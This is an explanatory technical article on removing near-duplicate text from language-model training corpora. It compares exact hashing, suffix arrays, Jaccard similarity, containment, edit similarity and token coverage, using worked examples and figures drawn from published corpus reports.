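# Removing near-duplicate text from language-model training data by token coverage

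## What duplicate text is and why it matters in training data

A large language model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that is now usually trillions of words long. Its makers gather most of the text from the web and add computer code, books and scientific papers. Much of this text occurs more than once. Exact copies take little computation to find, but near-duplicates, which may differ by a date, a headline or a comma, are harder to detect. Engineers who use token coverage measure what share of a document also occurs in other text, and remove the document if that share passes a threshold.

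The share is measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads, which are usually words or parts of words. The number of tokens in a word depends on the model's vocabulary. For example, *From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 4.15 tokens per Armenian word in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 4.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. The phrase "the court rejected the appeal" contains three 3-grams: "the court rejected", "court rejected the" and "rejected the appeal". Short n-grams recur by chance, since thousands of writers use phrases like "on the other hand". But people who express the same idea independently almost never write the same fifty tokens in a row, so a shared run that long nearly always means that one text copies the other or that both quote a third. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) based their search for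 copies on this observation in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, which the makers of later corpora routinely cite.

### Where the copies come from

Crawlers, the programs that fetch and store web pages, produce many of the copies. Common Crawl, the public archive from which most open corpora draw, crawls the web repeatedly and stores an unchanged page again each time. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) measured this repetition in a smaller archive of 26 half-yearly crawls of German university websites, made between 2012 and 2025. Removing copies reduced the 785.8 million texts they extracted by 86%, to 111.3 million. About a third of these distinct texts appeared in two or more crawls, and 44,859 appeared in all 26. Copies also occurred within a single crawl, when the crawler fetched a page twice or found the same text at two addresses. The real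 extent of repetition was higher, because they merged only identical texts and a page whose footer had changed between crawls still counted as new.

News also produces near-duplicates, because an agency sells one story to many outlets and each prints it with its own heading or opening. Lee and colleagues found two versions of an Associated Press story that were identical except that one began with the place name Mineola, N.Y., and the other with the initials AP. Arakelyan and colleagues collected 5.8 million articles from fifteen years of Armenian news sites. Matching identical texts removed 6.5% of the articles, and a search for near-duplicates then removed 16.9% of the rest. The search had to accept looser matches than web corpora normally need, because reprinted news stories resemble one another less closely than copied web pages do.

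Some near-duplicates are generated from templates, so a program that looks for identical documents misses them. In C4, a web corpus that Google built, Lee and colleagues found a page advertising flights from Halifax to Basel and another advertising flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Only the places, dates and number of weekly flights differed. Wikipedia also has templated pages, which list the winners of different categories of one award or the results of sports matches.

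Legal and commercial boilerplate is the most heavily repeated text. Every shop that uses the same software may publish the same terms and conditions. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model, found that the size of a group of near-duplicates predicted its content. Small groups typically held successive versions of one document, such as a staff list edited over the years, while groups of a thousand documents or more usually held disclaimers and terms of service. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among repeated lines and sentences at the Chinese company Tencent. The most frequent were page templates, navigation menus, licence statements and advertisements. Those with few copies were more varied, and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations, reposted passages and text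 carried over between versions of a document.

Programmers deliberately copy whole libraries into their own projects, so the same file sits in many repositories. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, kept one copy of each set of identical files when it assembled its code. It preferred the copy in the repository with the most stars and forks, which are GitHub's signs of popularity.

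Books repeat one another too, though unevenly. A search of the scanned library volumes covered in *Institutional Books* (2026) found 51.2 million groups of duplicate paragraphs, 96.2% of which spanned more than one volume. Yet about 43% of the books had no duplicate paragraphs, and the share of duplicates was under 5% in 80% of the books. A closer look at 24 volumes showed reprints, changed editions and second copies. The largest groups came from boilerplate that earlier cleaning had missed and from tables that the scanning software had misread.

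### How much there is

In 2021, Lee and colleagues measured near-duplication in four English corpora, all small by present standards. They counted two texts as near-duplicates if changing fewer than a fifth of the tokens would turn one into the other. In C4 (360 million web documents), 3.04% of examples had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the training set. The share was 13.63% in RealNews (31 million news articles), 0.39% in the English part of Wiki-40B (2.9 million Wikipedia pages), and 4.86% in LM1B (single sentences from news commentary).

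The numbers for C4 and RealNews come from text that had already been cleaned. Google had deleted repeated paragraphs from C4. The makers of RealNews had compared only the first hundred characters of each article, so the check missed reprints with a different opening line. This probably helps explain why so many reprints remained.

Averages also hide how unevenly the repetition was distributed. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4, 1.8 million of them, were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members, and one had 250,933. The best-known case is a 61-word sentence about wedding design, containing the phrase "brilliant ideas would be perfect if it can be applied in real", which occurred verbatim 61,036 times in C4's training text. Lee and colleagues also counted tokens inside any passage of fifty or more tokens that recurred verbatim, whether or not the rest of the document matched. These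 made up 7.18% of tokens in C4 and 19.4% in RealNews, so a good deal of the copying was in documents that were otherwise different.

Current corpora start from much larger, less filtered pools of text, and a much larger share of that text is duplicated. For Beam, Reflection began with 245 billion web pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers. Removing pages with identical text left 97 billion. The engineers then sorted the English pages by subject and searched each subject for near-duplicates.

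| English web pages on | Tokens before (trillions) | Tokens after (trillions) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.862 | 0.552 | 36.0% |
| Code | 2.422 | 1.167 | 51.8% |
| Science and engineering | 6.913 | 3.992 | 42.3% |
| Everything else | 100.815 | 46.956 | 53.4% |
| Total | 111.012 | 52.666 | 52.6% |

By this test, more than half of the text that survived exact matching was a near-copy of something else in the pool. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because Reflection tuned its search to miss as little as possible and accepted that it would delete some documents wrongly. In very repetitive groups, it also sometimes skipped the final comparison that would confirm a match. The difference from C4's 3.04% is also weak evidence about whether the web has become more repetitive, because Lee and colleagues counted documents in a cleaned corpus and Reflection counted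 tokens in a nearly raw one.

The Allen Institute for AI also found many near-duplicates in the web text it prepared for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 38.7 billion documents remained after the first quality filters. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion, a further 23% reduction. Differences in method may explain part of the gap between this figure and Reflection's 52.6%. The institute split its documents into 32 parts and searched each part separately, so it missed near-duplicates that were in different parts. It had also removed most low-quality pages beforehand, whereas Reflection removed duplicates before filtering.

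Text is still repeated within a corpus after near-duplicate documents have been removed. Wang and colleagues split one such corpus into lines. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the text by length, lines with two to four copies made up 21.8%, and lines with more than twenty copies made up 11.1%.

### Three reasons for concern

Training costs money by the token. A model learns by predicting each next token in its corpus and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch to reduce its errors, which takes as much computation for the fiftieth copy of a sentence as for the first. The wedding sentence alone added 3.7 million words to every pass over C4. Duplicates are wasteful even for a company with more text than it can use, because they take the place of other text. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, while its English web pool held 111 trillion. Wang and colleagues, drawing on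 earlier experiments, add that repeated data can harm a model out of proportion to its share of training, and that further training may not fully repair the damage.

Copies also encourage memorisation, a model's retention of particular training text. Memorisation shows when the model reproduces the text or when a test detects that the model trained on it. Memorising a proverb is harmless, but a model that memorises a person's telephone number from a web page may repeat it in an unrelated conversation, where its owner never meant it to appear. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on the original C4 copied about ten times as much text verbatim as models trained on deduplicated versions.

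Third, duplicates can make evaluation unreliable. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. They also follow training by measuring how well the model predicts a validation set, which is text held back from the corpus. Neither is a reliable test if the model has already trained on the material. When training data contains benchmark questions or answers, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect recall rather than ability. Near-duplicates can cause this problem by accident. If a developer splits a corpus into training and test portions at random, copies of the same news story can land in both. C4's wedding sentence appeared on both sides of the split, including 61 times in the validation set. To avoid this, Arakelyan and colleagues removed duplicates from their whole Armenian corpus before splitting it.

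### Repetition worth keeping

Some repetition is legitimate, and a tool that deletes every repeat does harm. A court judgment quotes the statute it applies, and a reviewer quotes the book. Wang and colleagues argue for treating short repeated passages more gently than long ones, because short expressions recur without any copying. Lee and colleagues urge strict deduplication but raise two concerns about it that they did not test. Removing repeated strings could delete credits and attributions, which recur across documents, and leave the borrowed content. It could also hurt performance on tasks that need memorised text, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up.

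Developers also repeat text deliberately. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, so it was trained on each token 1.73 times on average, and on each code token 2.32 times. K2-V2's developers used the number of copies as a rough sign of quality, reasoning that people tend to copy what they find useful. After reducing each group of near-duplicates to a single document, they gave web documents with two to five copies three times the normal weight in training, and those with more than a thousand copies ten times. This restored some of the repetition that deduplication had removed, but in amounts the developers controlled.

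## Exact matching and token coverage compared

Exact-match deduplication treats only identical strings as duplicates. Its matches are almost never wrong, but it can miss a copy in which one word has changed. Overlap-based deduplication measures how much wording two texts share and treats them as duplicates if the overlap passes a threshold. *FOLD* (2026), which presents a system for deduplicating growing collections, uses the common name "fuzzy deduplication" for this approach and describes it as the dominant technique for cleaning text corpora. Token coverage measures overlap by finding exact matches between short runs of tokens. It therefore differs from exact-match deduplication mainly in the length of the strings it compares and in what it does with a match.

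### Exact matching, from web addresses to passages

Comparing web addresses instead of text takes the least compute. C4 and RealNews include only one page for each web address. This rule keeps both copies when a site publishes one article at two addresses, and it discards a distinct text when a page's owner rewrites it between crawls.

Exact matching computes a hash of each document, a fixed-length number that depends on every character, and looks for hashes that repeat. Identical documents always have the same hash, and different documents almost never do. Comparing the documents themselves would be more reliable, but a corpus of billions of documents has too many pairs to check one by one.

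In *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) lowercased 1,372,052 documents from three collections of Somali text, standardized their spacing, and hashed them to find exact duplicates. Removing these duplicates cut 13.83% of the documents. Most of the duplicates came from HPLT v2, a multilingual web corpus that its publishers had already cleaned. Duplicates made up 17.27% of its Somali documents, compared with 0.16% of the Wikipedia articles. After some further cleaning, Dahir compared three-word runs in the remaining documents to find near-duplicates that hashing had missed, and removed another 10.57%.

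Lower-casing text before hashing it lets copies that differ only in capitalization match, and developers can normalize text further. Wang and colleagues replaced dates, prices, page numbers and other figures with placeholders, so that copies of a template with different numbers produced the same hash. They left code untouched, because changing a constant can change what a program does. Such replacements catch only the differences that developers anticipate. They would miss the flight advertisements in C4, which differ in city names as well as numbers. The K2-V2 developers also hashed their documents before searching for near-duplicates. *K2-V2* reports that the smallest groups found in the later search were typically documents with slight differences in formatting or wording, which the hashes had missed.

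Hashing units smaller than a document finds copying inside documents that otherwise differ. Google found C4's repeated paragraphs this way. Wang and colleagues cut documents at paragraph breaks, line breaks and the ends of sentences. They joined very short pieces to the text that followed, so that titles and list markers did not become separate units, and they kept blocks of code whole. Because each unit has a single hash, many machines can share the work of counting how often it occurs in the whole corpus. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses a repeat that crosses the edge of a unit or fills only part of one. For example, hashing paragraphs will not detect two sentences copied into the middle of a new paragraph.

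A suffix array removes the need to choose units in advance. A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. The word "banana", which Lee and colleagues use as their example, has six suffixes, one starting at each letter. Sorting them alphabetically gives this list:

| Suffix | Starts at letter | Opening letters shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | |
| ana | 4 | a |
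| anana | 2 | ana |
| banana | 1 | none |
| na | 5 | none |
| nana | 3 | na |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Any string that occurs twice in a text begins two suffixes, and sorting groups suffixes with the same beginning together. A program can therefore find every repeat by reading down the list once and comparing each suffix with its neighbour. Here "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice, starting at letters 4 and 2. It is the longest repeat in the word.

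Lee and colleagues' EXACTSUBSTR method finds strings that repeat across a whole corpus. They joined all the documents into one long sequence, built its suffix array, and recorded every pair of neighbouring suffixes that began with the same 50 or more tokens. The array takes 8 bytes of memory per token, and the running time grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, whereas comparing every pair of documents would take time proportional to its square. When two documents share a long enough string, the method deletes it from one of them and keeps the rest of that document.

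The deletions can leave a few words between two deleted passages that occur nowhere else but make little sense alone. To avoid leaving such fragments, the Allen Institute devised for Olmo 3 what *Olmo 3* calls a "fuzzy suffix array" strategy, which considers a whole stretch of a document at once.

The 50-token minimum also makes EXACTSUBSTR miss duplicates. In LM1B, the corpus of single sentences, 90% of the examples are shorter than 50 tokens, so EXACTSUBSTR could not match them even if they were identical. On LM1B it removed only about an eighth as much text as the search for near-duplicates did. It can also miss longer duplicates, because a copy with every fiftieth token altered has no unbroken matching run longer than 49 tokens.

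Exact search can also miss matches because of trivial differences unless the text is normalised first. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index, related to the suffix array, that takes up 0.44 times as much space as the text it covers. The index made 45.6 terabytes of text searchable, but the searches are case-sensitive, so a difference in capitalisation hides a match.

### Four measures of overlap

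Two of the measures in use today go back to Andrei Broder's 1997 paper *On the resemblance and containment of documents*. Broder wanted precise versions of two informal ideas, that one document is "roughly the same" as another and that one is "roughly contained" in another. He thought the standard measures of distance between strings captured neither idea well, and they required comparing whole documents in pairs.

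Broder first reduced each document to a plain sequence of tokens, dropping whatever he chose to ignore, such as punctuation and capitals. He then listed the document's n-grams, which he called shingles. The sentence "a rose is a rose is a rose" has eight words and five 4-grams, but only three of these are different, because two occur twice. Writing S(A) for the set of distinct n-grams in document A, he defined the resemblance of A and B as the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

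J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

The vertical bars mean "the number of items in". The ratio runs from 0, when the documents share no n-gram, to 1, when their n-gram sets are identical. Most engineers now call it Jaccard similarity, after an index that Jaccard published in 1912.

Containment has the same top line, but divides by the n-grams of one document only:

C(A in B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

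If B includes all of A, the containment of A in B is 1, however much else B holds. Containment is also called n-gram coverage. Engineers often compare A with the n-grams of everything else in the corpus instead of those of a single document. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compared ways of building training sets, used 13-grams and a Bloom filter, a compact record of the n-grams already seen. It removed paragraphs, and then documents, when the share of their 13-grams already seen passed a threshold. It counted every occurrence of an n-gram, while Broder's more efficient version counts each distinct n-gram once, so the two can give different values for a text that repeats itself.

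Edit similarity uses the texts as sequences. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting from 1 gives the similarity:

E(A, B) = 1 − (edit distance between A and B) / (length of the longer text)

On this scale, Lee and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 for near-duplicates. Reflection also used edit distance as the last check in its deduplication for Beam, because it accounts for token order throughout the document. The calculation is slow for long texts, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection skipped it for some very long documents.

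Token coverage counts tokens where containment counts n-grams. For a chosen minimum length n, it is the share of A's tokens that lie inside some run of at least n tokens that also occurs in B:

T(A by B) = (tokens of A inside a run of n or more that also occurs in B) / (all tokens of A)

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) gives a procedure for computing coverage with words as the units. The paper is about making models stop reproducing particular songs and books, and it uses coverage to measure how much of each one occurs in a training corpus. Starting at each word in turn, the program looks for a matching run of five words in the corpus and, if it finds one, extends it until the match ends. Coverage is the share of words that fall inside a match. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used the same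 ratio to test whether a text was in a model's training data. They gave the model the beginning of the text, measured how much of the true continuation its answers covered, and took high coverage as a sign that the model had trained on it.

Token coverage, as defined here, is closely related to suffix-array matching. When Lee and colleagues counted the tokens in C4's repeated passages, they in effect measured the token coverage of the whole corpus, with n set at 50. EXACTSUBSTR then deletes the covered tokens. A program that deduplicates documents by token coverage usually uses a shorter n and deletes a whole document if too large a share of its tokens is covered.

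### Loose names

Papers use these names loosely, so a threshold taken from one may mean something else in another. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* and Hallinan et al. both call their measure n-gram coverage, although it counts words or tokens. *Infini-gram mini* uses "lexical overlap" for the share of 50-character strings in a benchmark question that occur in a corpus. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), lexical overlap is the share of distinct two-word runs in one sample that also occur in another, and "n-gram overlap" is the same share for eight-word runs, so both are forms of containment.

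"Token overlap" can be a count rather than a share. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses it for the number of tokens in the near-duplicate documents that two corpora have in common. For Arabic, C4 and the multilingual corpus CulturaX have an overlap of more than 9 billion tokens.

Dahir's use of "coverage" may be the most misleading. Dahir judges a document's quality by the share of its distinct five-character strings that also occur in a selection of longer Somali Wikipedia articles, and kept only documents that scored above about 0.90. In deduplication, by contrast, a coverage of 0.95 is a reason to delete a document.

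### Two copies measured

Suppose a 100-token text has no repeated 5-grams. It then has 96 distinct 5-grams, one starting at each of the first 96 tokens. Someone pastes the whole text into a web page, bringing the page to 1,000 tokens. The page has 996 5-grams, again assuming no repeats, and 96 of them come from the pasted text.

The page contains every word of the text, but their Jaccard similarity is only 96/996, or 0.096, which would normally suggest two unrelated documents. Edit similarity is also low, at 0.10, because turning the text into the page takes 900 insertions. N-gram coverage and token coverage of the text by the page are both 1.0, because the page contains all 96 of the text's 5-grams and all 100 of its tokens.

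Token coverage depends on which document is measured, however. The text covers only 100 of the page's 1,000 tokens, so the page's token coverage is 0.10, which is also correct because nine tenths of the page is new. An engineer who wants to delete the short copy has to measure how much of it the page covers. A program that calculates only the page's coverage will keep both. Reflection faced this choice when it searched Beam's training data for benchmark questions. It measured the share of each question's n-grams that a training document contained, so that the document's length would not affect the result.

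When one text lies wholly inside another, their Jaccard similarity equals the number of n-grams in the shorter text divided by the number in the longer. A threshold of 0.8 therefore catches a complete copy only if the surrounding page adds no more than a quarter of the copy's length. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it would also remove documents that share a little text but contain a lot of unique text.

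If someone publishes the 100-token text on its own but replaces every tenth token with a word that does not occur in the original, ten unchanged runs of nine tokens remain. Each run contains five 5-grams, so 50 of the original 96 survive, and the n-gram coverage is 50/96, or 0.52. The two versions have 96 + 96 − 50 = 142 different 5-grams between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 50/142, or 0.35. All 90 unchanged tokens lie inside a surviving 5-gram, so token coverage is 0.90. Edit similarity is also 0.90, because ten replacements turn one version into the other.

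| | Whole text inside a 1,000-token page | Every tenth token replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Identical documents | No | No |
| Longest shared run | 100 tokens | 9 tokens |
| Jaccard similarity, 5-grams | 0.096 | 0.35 |
| Edit similarity | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| n-gram coverage of the original, 5-grams | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Token coverage of the original, 5-grams | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Token coverage of the original, 13-grams | 1.0 | 0 |

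Only token coverage with 5-grams would flag both copies at a threshold of 0.8. A suffix-array search for 50-token strings would find the pasted copy but miss the altered one, because no matching run in the altered copy is longer than nine tokens.

Token coverage is higher than n-gram coverage for the altered copy because one changed token breaks several n-grams. As Broder noted, the number broken equals the number of tokens in an n-gram. Replacing one word in the middle of a document breaks five 5-grams but removes only one token from the covered total, provided that the tokens on either side still belong to unbroken runs. If no n-gram repeats within a document, its token coverage is never lower than its n-gram coverage. An engineer who switches measures without changing the threshold will therefore delete a different amount of text.

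The last row of the table shows a weakness of token coverage, which is that its value depends heavily on the minimum run length. For the altered copy, coverage stays at 0.90 for every n from 5 to 9 and drops to 0 at n = 10, because the unchanged runs are only nine tokens long. n-gram coverage falls more gradually, from 0.52 for 5-grams to 0.11 for 9-grams, and also reaches 0 at n = 10. Hallinan and colleagues tested the Creativity Index, which avoids relying on one length by adding up the uncovered share over a range of lengths. A text that shares only short runs with another then gets an intermediate score.

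Edit similarity also gives the altered copy a high score, but calculating it requires comparing the two texts. Lee and colleagues calculated it only for pairs that MinHash, a quick method of estimating Jaccard similarity, had flagged as likely matches. With their settings, the chance that MinHash would flag a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 is below one in a million. Their pipeline would therefore almost never check the altered copy, even though its edit similarity is high enough to count as a duplicate.

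Broder uses the sentences "a rose is a rose is a rose" and "a rose is a flower which is a rose" to show that a short n can overstate overlap. Their Jaccard similarity is 60% for single words, 50% for two-word runs and 43% for three-word runs. The containment of the first sentence in the second is 1.0 at all three lengths, even though the first does not appear in the second, because the second has all the same runs in a different arrangement. At four words, containment drops to a third.

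### How the methods compare on real text

Broder tested resemblance on more than 30 million documents that the AltaVista search engine had collected from the web, and grouped those that resembled one another by at least 50%. This produced 3.6 million groups containing 12.3 million documents. In 2.1 million of the groups, which held 5.3 million documents, all the members were identical. The other 7 million documents were in groups that mixed identical and similar texts, so exact matching would have found only part of the repetition.

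Exact matching of passages and near-duplicate matching of whole documents find much of the same text. Lee and colleagues report that 77% of the training examples that their near-duplicate search removed from C4 also contained a repeated string of at least 50 tokens. Only the near-duplicate search found the other 23%. Exact matching with a suffix array found repeated passages in documents that were not similar overall, and it marked more text on most of the corpora. Since each method finds text the other misses, some developers run both. After removing exact and near-duplicate documents from Olmo 3's web text, the Allen Institute used suffix arrays to remove repeated boilerplate.

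Jaccard similarity and containment also differ in practice. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, assembled 298,102 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918, mostly scanned issues of periodicals. Comparing five-word runs and deleting documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more removed only 418 of them. Kocur then set aside 2,944 documents for testing. In 51 of these, at least nine tenths of the five-word runs also occurred in the training text. Some were issues of the same newspaper that a library had catalogued twice, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just under the threshold. Others were copies of the same book scanned by two libraries.

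After repeated checks, Kocur moved 180 of the 2,944 test documents (about 6%) back into the training text because at least half of each document's five-word runs appeared there. This is strong evidence that the Jaccard search had missed copies, although the two measures are not quite equivalent. Kocur compared each test document with all the training text at once, so the shared runs could have come from many different documents.

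Part of the difference is due to scale. For two documents with equal numbers of n-grams, a containment of c corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of c/(2 − c). A Jaccard threshold of 0.8 therefore requires a containment of about 0.89. Two such documents that share four fifths of their n-grams have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.67, so a search with that threshold would miss them.

### False alarms

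A measure that accepts short matches will sometimes flag text that nobody copied. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* reports that 98.6% of its 4,663 songs, books and other works shared at least one five-word run with a mixture of text prepared for training Olmo 3, so a single match of that length is no sign of copying. The risk is greater when the program compares a document with a whole corpus. Five ordinary words in a row will occur somewhere in a trillion words of text, and an original document can reach high coverage from fragments in thousands of unrelated pages. Raising n to 13, as DataComp-LM did, makes accidental matches much rarer, but it also misses copies like the one with every tenth token replaced.

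Another remedy is to ignore common phrases. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) describes a search that used 7-grams to find copying between scientific articles. The search discarded a 7-gram as "common" if many separate groups of authors had used it, on the reasoning that such a phrase does not indicate copying. Scientists often reuse their own paragraphs, so the method counted all authors linked by joint papers as one group. Otherwise, a copied sentence that one team repeated in twenty articles could have been discarded as a common phrase.

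Very short texts cause false alarms even with exact search. *Infini-gram mini* looked for benchmark questions in large corpora and found that 1% to 3.1% of the questions it flagged as heavily overlapping matched only by coincidence. One was "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs on a web page in a string of unrelated sentences. Longer questions rarely cause this problem because they contain enough identifying detail.

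Grouping duplicates adds further errors. Programs usually link every matching pair, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group. Broder warned that resemblance is not transitive. Each draft of a paper may be roughly the same as the one before, but the hundredth is probably quite unlike the first.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model for Tamil, reports this problem in a search of 87.7 million documents for near-duplicates. Boilerplate shared by many news sites had linked unrelated articles into one group of 259,644 documents. Keeping only one document from that group would have deleted unrelated articles, so in large groups the developers dropped a document only if it directly matched a better one. They found the problem by reading the largest groups, because the size of the reduction alone would not have revealed it.

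### Copies with different words

All of these measures compare wording, so none of them detects a text that says the same thing in other words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists paraphrases and translations among the copies that can have low Jaccard similarity, and calls deduplication "a practical but imperfect control on repetition". A Spanish translation of an English article shares almost no n-grams with it apart from names and numbers. Token coverage has the same limitation because it also requires unbroken runs of identical tokens.

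The failure can occur within one language when the spelling differs. Kocur's corpus combined scans of old Polish print with a library of clean transcriptions in modern spelling. When both contained the same literary work, the two editions shared few word sequences, so the search did not identify them as the same text. Errors in the scans made matching harder. In the passages that Kocur could correct by hand, nearly 5% of the words were wrong. If such errors fell at random, they would corrupt about a fifth of all five-word sequences.

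Some developers therefore also compare documents by meaning. A model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a web corpus whose makers first removed near-duplicates using n-grams, then looked for documents with similar meanings but different wording.

The developers found embedding similarity harder to interpret than n-gram overlap. The same score can stand for very different degrees of resemblance depending on the embedding model, so a threshold does not carry over from one model to another. Documents in a specialised technical field also get high similarity scores with one another because they use the same terminology. Deleting a document because of one high score would systematically remove rare technical material that the developers wanted to keep. Measures based on n-grams are less prone to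 this error, since two engineers can write about the same valve in the same vocabulary without writing the same thirteen words in a row.

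## Running token-coverage deduplication over a whole corpus

A computer can calculate in a fraction of a second how much of one document another covers, but a corpus of ten billion documents contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to check. Programs instead read the documents in sequence and build a searchable index of the n-grams in the text kept so far. Each new document then requires one lookup per n-gram, however much text came before it.

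### The procedure in order

1. Normalise the text and split it into tokens, using the same rules for every document, since a difference in capitals or spacing would hide a match.
2. Rank the documents by source and then by quality, and process the best first.
3. Slide a window of n tokens along the document and turn each n-gram into a hash.
4. Look up each hash in the index of text already kept.
5. Wherever the index contains an n-gram, mark all n of its tokens as covered.
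6. Divide the number of marked tokens by the number of tokens in the document.
7. If the result passes the threshold, drop the document, or delete only the marked passages.
8. Otherwise, keep the document and add its n-grams to the index.

Suppose the index holds the sentence "the court rejected the appeal on Monday and ordered a new trial", and the next document is the same sentence with "Tuesday" in place of "Monday". With n set at 5, the new sentence has twelve tokens and eight 5-grams. Five of the 5-grams include "Tuesday", so they are not in the index. The other three cover tokens 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 8 to 12. Together they cover eleven of the twelve tokens, for a coverage of 0.92. Counting matched 5-grams instead of tokens would give 3/8, or 0.38.

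The program needs to look up only runs of exactly n tokens. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* defines coverage by matching runs of n words or more, but every word in a longer match also lies in a match of exactly n words, so the coverage is the same.

The index is the main difficulty at this scale. Nearly every token starts a new n-gram, so the index needs about one entry for each token of kept text. At 8 bytes per hash, a trillion tokens would take up 8 terabytes, and the program has to search the index for every n-gram it reads. Most methods in use make the index smaller, and each loses some accuracy.

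### Coverage by one document or by the pool

An index of bare hashes does not record which document each n-gram came from, so the program can only measure coverage by all the kept text combined. To measure coverage by a single document, it must store a document number with each hash and count matches separately for each document. This takes more memory, and looking up a common n-gram returns a long list of documents.

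The two measures give different results for a page assembled from several sources. If a 1,000-token page copies 300 tokens from each of three articles, its pooled coverage is 0.9, but no single article covers more than 0.3 of it. Deleting the page makes sense if the aim is to avoid training on the same text twice, because only 100 of its tokens are new. But pooled coverage also adds up accidental matches, which become more common as the corpus grows.

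*LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) compared pooled methods with MinHash on sets of 50,000 scientific articles with planted duplicates. Some duplicates were the same article run through different text-extraction software, and others were randomly shortened copies. The pooled n-gram methods had the highest recall (the share of duplicates found) but lower precision (the share of flagged documents that are duplicates) than MinHash, especially when only 10% or 20% of the articles were duplicates. MinHash found between 70% and 90% of the duplicates.

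This result probably overstates the weakness of pooled coverage. Khan and colleagues tuned each method on a separate, balanced set of 24,000 documents, where the best threshold for the pooled methods was 0.2. An article therefore counted as a duplicate if a fifth of its 5-grams had occurred before, which is easy to reach in a field with many stock phrases. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false positives but missed more shortened or garbled copies.

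### Which copy survives

A program that deduplicates a corpus in sequence keeps the first copy it reads and deletes later ones. If the order is arbitrary, it may keep a scraped copy full of advertisements and delete the publisher's clean page. Reflection therefore ranked Beam's documents by preferred source, then by quality, and broke ties with a fixed rule so that the result did not depend on chance. When a text appeared in both the training set and the validation or test set, Lee and colleagues kept the held-out copy and deleted the training copy.

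Order also matters when a short text sits inside a long page. If the program reads the page first, it drops the short text because the page covers all of it. If it reads the short text first, it keeps both because the short text covers only a small part of the page. An engineer can reduce this problem by processing longer documents first among those of equal quality, or by checking paragraphs as well as whole documents. A program that checks paragraphs and has already read the short text deletes the copied paragraph from the page and keeps the rest.

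Sequential processing also avoids some of the errors that come from linking matching pairs into groups. If draft B resembles draft A, and draft C resembles B but not A, linking puts all three in one group and keeps only A. Deleting the lower-ranked member of every matching pair also leaves only A, even though B, the only text that resembled C, is gone. Sequential processing drops B without adding its n-grams to the index of kept text, so it compares C only with A and keeps C.

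Token-coverage deduplication is slow to run over a whole corpus because each decision depends on all the earlier ones. Khan and colleagues spread the hashing over many processors but updated their index one document at a time, because two machines working at once could both accept copies of the same text. Many developers instead split the corpus into parts, called shards, and deduplicate each separately, which leaves copies that fall into different shards. In one set of trials, *DataComp-LM* projected a final corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens from a search in 32 shards and 1.3 trillion from a single search with the same settings.

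### DataComp-LM's Bloom filter

A Bloom filter replaces the stored hashes with a long row of bits, all 0 at the start. To add an n-gram, the program applies several hash functions to it. Each function picks one position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To look up an n-gram, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the n-gram is new. If all are 1, the program has probably seen the n-gram before, but other n-grams may have set those bits by coincidence.

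DataComp-LM's method does not mark tokens. It measures the share of n-grams that the filter already contains, for paragraphs and documents in the same pass:

1. Estimate the number of tokens in the corpus, choose a false-positive rate, and create a filter of the right size.
2. Split each document into paragraphs at the line breaks and into tokens by standard rules. Start two counters at zero, one for n-grams checked and one for n-grams found.
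3. Leave any paragraph of fewer than 13 tokens as it is, which protects items such as the ingredients in a recipe.
4. In every other paragraph, check each 13-gram against the filter and update the counters. If the filter contains more than 80% of them, delete the paragraph. Otherwise, add the new ones to the filter.
5. After the last paragraph, divide the number found by the number checked. If the result is above 0.8, drop the whole document.

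The algorithm allows different lengths for the shortest and longest n-grams, but the developers settled on 13 for both.

Steps 4 and 5 can remove a paragraph from the corpus entirely, because the program adds a new paragraph's n-grams to the filter before it decides whether to keep the document. Suppose 85% of a page's 13-grams are already in the filter and the rest come from one original paragraph. The program drops the page, but the original paragraph's n-grams stay in the filter. If another page contains the same paragraph, the program deletes that copy as a duplicate, so no copy remains in the corpus. Adding n-grams only after deciding whether to keep the whole document, as in the general procedure above, avoids this loss.

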